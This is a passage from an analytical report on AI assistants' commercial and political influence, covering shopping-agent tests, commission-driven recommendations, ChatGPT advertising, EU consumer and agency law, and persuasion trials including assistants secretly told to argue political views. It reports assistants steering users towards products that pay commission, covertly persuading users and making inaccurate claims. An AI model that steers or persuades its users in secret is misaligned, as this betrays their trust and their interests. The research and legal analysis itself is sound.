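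The authority also ran an experiment, described in PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. In May 2026 it put 550 questions about electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport to ChatGPT and Gemini, and recorded which websites each one visited and which it cited. For questions about what to buy, ChatGPT consulted Reddit 87.4% of the time but cited it in only 1.0% of its answers. For questions about completing a purchase, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 87.0% of the time.

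A shopper who clicked on ChatGPT's citations would therefore have missed Reddit, the site it visited most. If a kettle maker had filled Reddit with fake praise, the citations would not have revealed it. The authority warns that its tests were not statistically significant. A model may also consult a page without being influenced by it. The authority tested the models through developer interfaces, so people using the ordinary apps may get different results.

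The authority makes six recommendations, none of which calls for a new ban on preferencing. It wants governments to enforce existing law fully, try guidance before legislation, and make any new rules at EU level. It asks competition authorities to watch the marketplaces that distribute AI models, the criteria agents use to select and rank services, and investments and partnerships between large technology companies and agent developers. It also says that companies should let users take their data to another agent, and that no dominant company should control the technical standards for shopping through agents.

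The most useful proposal is that public bodies such as PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital platforms, should analyse agents technically. A regulator that asked agents the same few hundred questions every month, and varied the prices and sellers at random as researchers have done in mock shops, might notice favouritism that no individual shopper could see.

### Recommendation power

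If such tests found that an assistant kept recommending the £23 kettle, somebody would still have to explain why this was harmful. Franck and Peitz (2026) offer a way to do so in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*. They say a company has recommendation power when it controls what users notice and consider, and when sellers depend on it to reach those users. A magazine that reviews kettles has some control over what its readers consider, but kettle makers don't depend on it much because they have many other ways to reach customers.

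Franck and Peitz point out that the right comparison is not a complete, unsorted list, since nobody wants to read about 900 kettles. Choosing is the service. They represent it with a score for each product:

score = v − αp

Here v is the company's estimate of what the product is worth to the user, p is its price, and α (alpha) is the weight the ranking gives to price. The assistant recommends the product with the highest score. If α is 1, it picks the product that leaves the user best off, and if α is 0, it ignores price. Ignoring price can be reasonable, because a higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller. A company that cares equally about both has no reason to consider price when it ranks products that cost the same to make.

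Commission can be added to the same score. Suppose both kettles are worth £30 to the woman, and the assistant's company earns £4 in commission on the more expensive one.

| Kettle | Price | Commission | Score if α = 0 | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 1, plus commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | £20 | None | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Dearer | £23 | £4 | 30 | 7 | 11 |

An assistant that puts the user first picks the cheaper kettle. One that ignores price rates the two kettles equally. One that values its company's commission as highly as the user's money picks the more expensive kettle, and would do so for any commission above £3.

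Franck and Peitz divide the possible harms into foreclosure and exploitation. Foreclosure weakens competition. The assistant might send customers away from the one seller whose low prices force the others to keep theirs down, or punish shops that offer a better deal on their own websites. Exploitation takes more money from users or sellers. In the kettle example, the company steers the user towards the offer that earns it more. More subtly, it might make the unpaid recommendations worse, so that sellers have to buy the prominence they used to get free.

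In their view, these harms can occur without self-preferencing, as in the kettle example, where the company makes no kettles. Self-preferencing also does not always cause these harms. A law aimed at self-preferencing will therefore miss some harmful recommendations and catch some harmless ones.

To prove harm, Franck and Peitz would have an investigator measure what the assistant recommends and how much this changes what people buy, establish what would have happened under a different rule, find the cause of the unequal treatment, and check that this treatment does the alleged damage. Experiments on shopping agents help a good deal with the measurement. The cause is harder to find from outside, because the assistant may recommend a more expensive kettle simply because it has better reviews.

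The second is the easiest to get wrong, because sellers respond to the rule. For example, an assistant might refuse to recommend any kettle above £22. If prices stay fixed, this hurts people who would have paid £25 for a quieter one. But the maker of the quiet kettle may cut its price to £22 to be recommended again. The rule then helps those buyers, and an investigator who assumed fixed prices would wrongly conclude that it hurt them.

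The DMA is attractive because the Commission could fine Google under it after comparing how prominently Google displayed different services, without assessing the effects on prices. To pursue OpenAI under ordinary competition law, an authority would have to do most of the work that Franck and Peitz describe.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for people who use the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. It said a labelled advertisement would appear below the answer when a product was relevant to the conversation. Someone who asks for a recipe, for example, might see an advertisement for a food-delivery company. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that by the end of August, OpenAI had announced that advertisers would be able to use ChatGPT across Europe as well.

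The company has an obvious reason to want the money. In March 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so the great majority pay nothing. Agents also cost more to run than chatbots. PPC Land cites an estimate by the accounting firm EY that a complex agent task costs $1.20 (around 90p) on average, compared with 4 cents for a single chatbot response in 2023. A 4% commission on a £23 kettle would cover the cost of such a task.

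OpenAI promised in January that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. It said that users could turn off personalisation and that the more expensive subscriptions would stay free of advertising. It also promised not to show advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, or beside conversations about sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. It said that it did not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it.

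If OpenAI keeps the first promise, its advertisements are much less worrying than the chatbots in the e-book trial, which praised sponsored books in their own voice. A labelled box below the answer resembles a newspaper advertisement. The promise also rules out the subtler exploitation that Franck and Peitz describe, in which a company makes its unpaid answers worse. But outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI is keeping the promise, because they don't know what ChatGPT would have recommended if OpenAI had no advertisers.

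OpenAI's promises about data keep the conversation from advertisers but still let OpenAI use it to decide which advertisement to show. The unemployed man who talks to his assistant at midnight has told it that he is out of work, worried about the rent and not speaking to his brother. A search engine might have learned only that he wanted a CV template. A company that sells expensive career coaching would pay more to reach him than to reach a random adult, and it can benefit without knowing his name.

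Advertising also makes his attachment more valuable to OpenAI, because each additional conversation is another opportunity to earn money. If he paid a fixed monthly fee, his two hours a night would use computing power and bring in nothing extra. The trials of attachment suggest that moderate warmth makes people want to come back, so a company paid by advertisers has a financial reason to build it in. If its staff test two versions of the model and keep the one that brings in more revenue, they may choose the warmer one without intending to or ever discussing loneliness.

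This argument is plausible, but it makes subscriptions look safer than they are. A company that sells subscriptions also profits when people cannot bear to cancel. The complaint against Replika alleged that it encouraged dependence in order to sell upgrades, and users became attached to GPT-4o before ChatGPT carried any advertising. Advertising adds another motive to encourage attachment, but there is no evidence so far that it has made ChatGPT warmer.

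Other companies have decided against advertising. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave up its advertising tests in early 2026 because it feared losing users' trust, according to the French opinion. Anthropic said in February that it would keep its assistant Claude free of advertising so that the aim of helping users would guide its answers. This commitment is a selling point as well as a principle, and either company could reverse its decision.

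The DSA will make OpenAI's advertising in Europe easier to study. OpenAI will have to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements it shows and consider its advertising system when it assesses risks. Rijo gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the duties to start in January 2027. The archive would show that a coaching company had bought advertisements, but probably not what the man had said just before he saw one.

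### What a paid recommendation must disclose

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already bans showing search results without clearly disclosing that somebody paid for an advertisement or a higher ranking. The practice is on the directive's list of those that are always illegal, so a regulator does not have to prove that anyone was misled or lost money.

A question such as "which kettle should I buy?" looks much like a search, and the Commission's decision to classify ChatGPT as a search engine makes that easier to argue. It is harder to decide whether a ranking was "paid" for. Under the 2019 law that added this ban, a higher commission counts as payment if it specifically leads to a higher ranking, but a standard fee that every seller pays does not. If the £23 kettle came first because its maker offered £4 when others offered nothing, the company had to say so. If every seller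 paid the same percentage and the assistant favoured expensive products, this ban might not apply.

The directive's general rules would probably fill that gap. They forbid a company from hiding the commercial purpose of what it tells a consumer, or leaving out important information, if this is likely to change an average person's decision. Most people would want to know that the company behind their assistant earns more when they spend more. Even a £3 loss is enough in principle. The UK has similar rules, and since April 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking them.

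Disclosure labels, however, hardly helped in the e-book trial, and they are no use to someone who tells an agent to buy a kettle and never looks at the screen.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive and add nearly twenty new obligations. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains the main ones. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until twelve months after the act became law.

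Article 10 is probably the most important for assistants. It would ban any company that deals with consumers from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The DSA has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. Under EU law, any software can be an online interface, so an assistant should qualify. Instructing an assistant to disparage every unsponsored product looks like operating an interface manipulatively, though companies will no doubt argue that Article 10 covers buttons and menus, not advice. The Commission could also add specific designs to a banned list without a new law each time.

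The rules on advertising are weaker than the argument about intimate data requires. Article 12 would forbid advertising based on profiling when it uses especially sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, or when the company is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor. The man's unemployment and his quarrel with his brother are not on the list of sensitive data. An advertisement matched only to his current conversation might not count as profiling. The Commission's own impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it.

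The proposal would also reword the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people in a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair their judgement. This change might help him more, since losing a job could plausibly qualify.

Article 11 of the proposal is also oddly strict about human persuaders compared with AI assistants. It would require influencers to label every paid recommendation as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". It defines influencers as traders who use their popularity with an audience, which does not naturally describe a chatbot talking to one person. Someone paid to recommend kettles to 5,000 followers would have to use one of these labels, but Article 11 would not require them for an assistant's paid recommendations to ten million people.

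In *The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law*, a commentary written before the proposal, Busch called shopping by AI agents the "blind spot" in the political debate and wanted the EU's rules to be "agent-ready". A ban on manipulative interfaces only partly addresses the problem, because when an agent reads the shops' pages and pays, the consumer may see only a receipt. If a shop manipulates the agent, a court would have to decide whether deceiving the software also counts as deceiving the consumer.

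The proposal would also let the Commission investigate practices that affect consumers across much of the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. At present national authorities do most of this enforcement, and few of them can afford to test an assistant in a laboratory.

### The case for enforcing the law that exists

Some lawyers and economists think Europe already has enough rules. ICLE, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that the open-ended standards of competition law can adapt as markets change, while tailor-made laws such as the DMA risk going out of date. A fair example is that the Commission must now decide whether a DMA category from the era of voice assistants covers ChatGPT. Most of the organisations the French authority consulted also wanted to keep the rules stable, partly because a new law takes years to write. The Commission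 found the DMA fit for purpose and did not propose to revise it.

A recent case supports this view. In January 2026 Meta stopped rival AI chatbots from using the business version of WhatsApp, leaving its own assistant as the only one there. The Commission objected under ordinary competition law, and by June it had ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continued. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said, "Competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". The order took five months, much less than the fourteen years of the first Google case.

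The DMA led to a similar result in July, when the Commission told Google to give competing AI services equal access to features on Android phones (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). If people can easily switch assistants, a company that gives poor advice should lose customers.

But people switch assistants only over problems they notice, such as slowness or rudeness. The woman likes her kettle, so she has no reason to suspect that the advice was poor. Competition between assistants might even make matters worse for her, because the company that takes the most commission can afford to offer the best free service. The two cases were also about which assistants people can reach, and neither examined what an assistant recommends.

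Ordinary competition law also requires a dominant company. Three companies with a combined share of 84% are not automatically dominant, individually or jointly. PPC Land has reported that ChatGPT alone has about two thirds of the chatbot market, and EU courts usually presume dominance above 50%. OpenAI would reply that shoppers can also use Google, Amazon or a shop's own website, which is a good argument for purchases such as a kettle.

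The argument for enforcing existing law is much stronger for consumer law, which applies to companies of every size and already forbids hidden payment for ranking. If national authorities regularly tested assistants and demanded commission records, they could probably deal with the most obvious cases of secret preferencing without a new statute. Consumer law does little, however, about an assistant that discloses its commission in small print and then recommends the more expensive product.

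### The duty of loyalty

A human agent could not do that so easily. Suppose the woman had paid a personal shopper to find her a kettle. If he knew about the £20 one, said nothing and took £4 from the seller of the £23 one, he would have broken his duty of loyalty, even if the £23 kettle was excellent. He could lawfully take the money only if he told her about it properly and she agreed.

English courts apply this rule strictly. An adviser negotiated the purchase of a hotel in Monte Carlo for a group of investors and took €10 million from the seller without properly telling them. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that the money belonged to the investors, who did not have to show that they had paid too much.

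This would be very helpful against diffuse harm, because a law firm would only need to know how much secret commission the company received, not what each user lost. If the company took £4 in secret commission on each of ten million purchases, it would owe £40 million, and the figure would be in its own accounts.

It is hard to identify anyone who owes the duty. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. Software cannot agree to anything and has no money to repay anyone. The main American restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. On that view, the woman is bound by the purchase as if she had made it herself, and nobody has breached a duty of loyalty to her.

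Unlike a pen, an AI agent can still take instructions from its manufacturer after the user has bought it. The legal scholar Christina Lee uses the term "shadow principals" for the parties whose interests an AI agent may also serve while the user believes it works only for her. The company that trained the model is the obvious example. The business that runs the shopping service may be another, and a seller who pays for priority could have a similar influence. Under ordinary agency law, a person who secretly works for both sides of a sale faces serious legal consequences. But the user of an AI agent cannot see its other principals, and the law does not clearly recognise them.

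Courts could solve this by deciding that the company owes the duty of loyalty, since it offers to act for users and controls how the agent behaves. In England, the company would resist by relying on an August 2025 Supreme Court decision about car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders. The court held that the dealers owed no such duty, because they were plainly selling cars for their own profit and had never undertaken to put the customer first. One customer still won under a consumer credit law, partly because the commission was so large and he had not been properly told about it.

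An AI company would say that it is like the car dealer, which everyone knows is there to make money. The woman's lawyer would say that the company is more like the hotel adviser, because it sells no kettles and advertises its product as a personal assistant that gets things done for her. If a company tells the public that its agent works for them, it seems fair to hold the company to that claim. The wording of the advertisements would then matter a great deal, and a cautious company could promote a "shopping tool" instead.

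Legislators could avoid this by imposing the duty on any company whose AI agent spends a user's money. They would have to decide how much disclosure is enough to lift it. If one sentence in the terms of service counts as consent, almost every user will have consented. They would also have to let companies earn a living, perhaps by allowing a flat commission that is the same for every product, so that the company gains nothing by choosing one kettle over another. (It should be a fixed sum, because a percentage would still reward the dearer one.)

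A duty of loyalty would not cover every failure in the experiments on shopping agents. If the assistant chose the £23 kettle only because it was in the top row, no seller paid for the choice, so the woman would have no commission to recover and could claim only in negligence, for £3.

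## Experiments on how far chatbots shift political opinions

A political opinion has no correct value, so researchers can measure only whether a chatbot changed it and by how much. They cannot calculate a financial loss, as they could for a bad product recommendation. In most experiments, researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, which is not an ordinary assistant's purpose. The results are therefore better evidence of how far a chatbot can shift an opinion than of what happens to a voter who spends a year asking one about rents, taxes and immigration.

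### Chatbots told to persuade

The largest set of experiments took place in Britain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 77,000 responses from adults who had talked to one of 19 AI models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue for. On average, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with a control group that had no such conversation. The conversations moved people 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message written by the same model.

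Lin and colleagues ran similar tests around real elections and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to what the person already thought. Participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

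In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* puts this at roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the previous two presidential elections.

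A four-point shift is likely to change the votes only of people near the middle of the scale. A Trump supporter who goes from 95 to 91 out of 100 still votes for Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

The effect was about three times as large among 1,500 voters in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. It exceeded ten points in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effects were probably larger because fewer people had made up their minds. Almost every American had an opinion of Donald Trump by late 2024, but few people had spent years thinking about psychedelics.

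### Why facts persuade, including false ones

Hackenburg and Tappin's team gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. When Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbots from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

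Speed seems to be AI's main advantage over human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still shifted people's opinions 4.6 points further. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

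Tailoring arguments to the listener helped surprisingly little. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models details such as a participant's age, party and reasons for holding an opinion, but this added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are mildly reassuring about AI companions, which know a great deal about their users. They do not settle the matter, though, because nine facts on a form are far less information than a user may confide in a companion over two years.

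Training helped more. The 2025 team built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then sent the participant that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the much larger GPT-4o. A campaign with a modest budget could do the same without having to get past a big AI company's safeguards.

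The more persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims in the British experiments as accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those promoting their opponents, even though all the chatbots were told to be truthful.

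The falsehoods do not seem to explain why the models persuade people. When the 2025 team told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the contest with the debaters, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell which conversations contained more false claims. Perhaps models make false claims because they run out of accurate ones when they have to produce 25 facts in nine minutes.

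If so, chatbots would keep much of their influence even if they were perfectly accurate. A chatbot can also mislead by making some true claims and leaving out others, as one of the researchers observes in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

### How long the shift lasts and whether people act on it

Most of the shift fades. About a third of it remained when Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants more than a month later, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on the contest with the debaters in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

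Even so, 1.9 points is quite a lot to remain from a 15-minute conversation the previous year. Because the effect fades, a chatbot that argues for a candidate in the last week of a campaign should win more votes than one that does so months earlier.

Opinions affect an election only if people act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

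The approaches that changed the most opinions differed from those that won the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue worked very well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

This suggests a kind of political influence that opinion surveys would miss. A party can win an election by getting more of its own supporters to vote, so an assistant that encouraged only one side's supporters could help that side without changing anyone's mind. The effect on turnout would probably be much smaller than the effect on petitions, since signing a petition takes a minute and voting can take an hour.

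### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same ability can leave people better informed. Researchers have had chatbots talk to people who believe in conspiracy theories and answer their reasons with evidence. A review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that such conversations reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That would move someone in the middle of the group past about 17% of the others. Few other ways of arguing with conspiracy theorists work nearly as well.

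Chatbots may also make political opponents dislike each other less. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Democrats spent five minutes asking a chatbot that played a typical Republican what Republicans think about environmental policy. A control group debated whether cats or dogs are better. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the chatbot played either a member of the participant's own party who disagreed with them or an opponent who agreed. Hostility fell in the first experiment, and polarisation fell in the second.

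Results like these depend on the participants and their existing views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an experiment with 336 people, found that chatbots seemed to convince moderates more easily, while people with extreme views sometimes held them more firmly when a chatbot disagreed. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, chatbots moved people in the direction the researchers chose. Thomas Costello led one in 2024 in which chatbots reduced such beliefs and another in 2026 in which they persuaded people to adopt them.

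### People who had asked only for help

The voter who asks about rents does not expect an argument, whereas someone who argues with a pro-Trump chatbot knows it is designed to persuade. The experiments closest to her situation are therefore those in which people thought they were simply getting help.

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans. They gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, without telling them which. In one task, participants used the model to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. About four in five began by asking what the topic was. Democrats who used the conservative version came to view conservative ideas more favourably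 than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version came to view them less favourably than Republicans who used the neutral one.

In the other task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, and they asked the model for feedback. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. People who noticed the slant were no less influenced by it.

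The researchers made the slant strong and chose topics on which few people have firm opinions, so the effects are probably larger than usual. But on two topics that liberals tend to support, members of both parties moved in a liberal direction after talking to the neutral version, which had not been instructed to take sides. Fisher and colleagues suspect that people had no party line to follow on such obscure subjects. An assistant may therefore shift opinions on a new issue without anybody at the company planning it.

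Writing aids can have a similar effect. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. The suggestions changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) reported the same kind of shift in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*.

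*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write alone search their memory for something to say, whereas people with an AI writing aid spend more of their time judging and extending its suggestions. For example, a tenant starts an email to her MP about rents, and the software suggests a sentence saying that rent controls discourage building. She might never have thought of that point, but it is well put and she is in a hurry, so she keeps it and writes the next sentence to fit. By the end she has argued against rent controls, and she may come to oppose them because people tend to believe what they have argued for.

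In both kinds of experiment, people used a slanted system for a single session. The experiments show that influence does not require an open attempt to persuade, but they cannot show whether small effects accumulate over a year.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez and colleagues tested this more directly than earlier studies had. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and most of ChatGPT's other features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, in August 2026, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant for the next eight weeks, and one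 of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about basic income in one persuasive conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

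The hidden arguments had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Their effect on the overall measure of opinion was barely statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the figure of 1 percentage point was not significant.

The obvious explanation is that basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the group. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had never seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested financial topics to discuss. By the end, 40% had still not seen one. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI. Abortion would have been harder, since it came up in 0.04% of conversations.

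But rarity explains only part of the result. Among people whom the hidden arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and users who gave the assistant more opportunities were no more persuaded. Both models were capable of persuasion, since in a separate test each shifted people's views on basic income a long way in one open conversation. One of the two was Claude Sonnet 5, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found Claude models more persuasive than rivals from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A couple of sentences in a conversation about something else are probably too weak to change opinions much.

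The weekly surveys, the best evidence so far on whether influence builds up, showed no clear increase over the eight weeks. The effect was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had given the assistant a chance to influence them in the 24 hours before the final survey. That comparison is less reliable because people chose what to talk about, but it fits the general pattern of effects fading. If each small effect fades within days and the next comes two weeks later, they will not add up to much.

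Compared with people who had the ordinary assistant, users also rated theirs as slightly more biased and were slightly less keen to go on using it. They did not use it any less during the trial, but they were being paid to use it.

### From the trial to an ordinary voter

The trial eases the fear that a company could secretly win over millions of people by slipping political remarks into conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. It is less reassuring about a voter who raises politics herself, because each time she asks about rents, she invites a political answer, and the whole answer is about that subject.

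An earlier part of the same project is closer to her case. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some participants and in a balanced way to the others. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.101. An undisclosed slant can therefore shift opinions fairly effectively if people ask about the subject.

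Much therefore depends on how often people ask chatbots about politics. In one week of September 2026, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Politics, public policy and social issues more broadly made up 5.75%. If ten million people each had ten conversations a week, these small shares would amount to about 10,000 requests for voting advice and 5.75 million conversations in which a slant could matter.

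NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how voters used AI to research their ballots, and even to choose candidates, before the American midterm elections in November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. Someone given the wrong deadline can miss the chance to vote even if their opinions don't change. These reports show that people asked chatbots for help with voting, but nobody seems to have measured yet whether the answers changed how they voted.

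There are good reasons to expect chatbots to have little effect on election results. People who ask them about politics tend to be interested in it already, and their opinions are the hardest to change. They also hear from newspapers, friends and the other party. Vargiu and Nai cite a realistic estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, despite heavy campaign spending. If both parties use persuasive chatbots, much of the effect should cancel out.

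That last argument applies to campaigns but not to a slant in the assistant itself. If one company's assistant leans slightly left on housing, the opposing party cannot make it lean right, and people who use only that assistant will not encounter one that does. The effects might still cancel if different assistants leaned in different directions and had similar numbers of users. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could go to the companies that build the most persuasive systems, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for.

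Goutbeek accepts that studies have so far found little effect on real elections, but thinks this may be because nobody has trained the current systems to produce a particular political outcome. If that is right, the lack of an effect reflects companies' present intentions more than what their products could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, and they kept the arguments mild to avoid suspicion. A company could also train its model to persuade, which made a large difference in the British experiments, or choose the sources the model draws on. A slant across many political topics would reach more users than one about basic income, but outsiders would also have more chances to catch it by comparing answers to the same questions over time.

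AI companions are the largest gap in this research. Nobody seems to have published a trial that measured whether using a companion for months changes someone's politics, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's scenario, in which a companion slowly makes a man more intolerant, remains an assumption. In the eight-week trial, the effect was nearly three times as large among users who had trusted the assistant beforehand as among those who had not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Those users had also had the assistant for only a month. A companion that agrees with its user would more plausibly harden his existing views than change them, but most of these experiments had the chatbot argue against what people believed.

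A slant could have an effect large enough to swing a close election but too small to detect in any experiment that researchers are likely to be able to afford. In the earlier invented example, the slant changed the vote of one user in 200, or half a percentage point. The estimate of 1 percentage point for basic income had a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no effect, an effect of half a point, or one several times larger. To detect half a point reliably, a trial of the same design would need well over 100,000 participants, all paid to use the assistant for weeks.

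## Dutch voting advice, Grok and the law on political influence

A regulator can test whether a chatbot leans towards a party by asking it the same questions many times and recording the answers, without measuring its effect on votes. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), did this shortly before the general election of 29 October 2025. It found a large distortion but could only warn people about it.

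### How the Dutch authority tested chatbots

Many Dutch voters use online voting aids because there are so many parties. The best known, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask people to respond to about 30 political statements and then show which parties hold similar views. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) used statements from both to build voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. It gave these profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, and asked which three parties suited each profile best. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the AP used 200 profiles for each party in parliament.

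Fifteen parties had seats at the time, so if the chatbots had matched every profile correctly, any two parties would together have come first about 13% of the time. But two parties came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% with one chatbot, according to the authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV, Geert Wilders' anti-immigration party, at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of Greens and Labour, at 25%. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party (BBB) first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

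The chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to most progressive profiles and the PVV to most conservative ones, and rarely named parties in the middle. The AP calls this a "vacuum-cleaner effect" in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that language models predict likely text, so it is not surprising if they name the party that seems a safe choice for one side of the spectrum. His explanation is plausible, but the AP could not look inside the systems to check it. Nor does it explain why the chatbots so often recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party that gets less press coverage.

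Real voters are not spread evenly across fifteen parties, so the test does not show how often an ordinary voter would get bad advice. But the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together won only about 30% of the vote, so the chatbots would have recommended them too often to a realistic mix of voters as well.

The test also does not show that anyone followed the advice. D66, a centrist liberal party that the chatbots seldom put first, narrowly won the most votes, and the CDA won 18 of the 150 seats. The chatbots clearly did not decide the election, though they could have taken a few thousand votes from either party without anybody noticing. According to the AP's report, 11% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the whole population.

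### Why the authority could only warn

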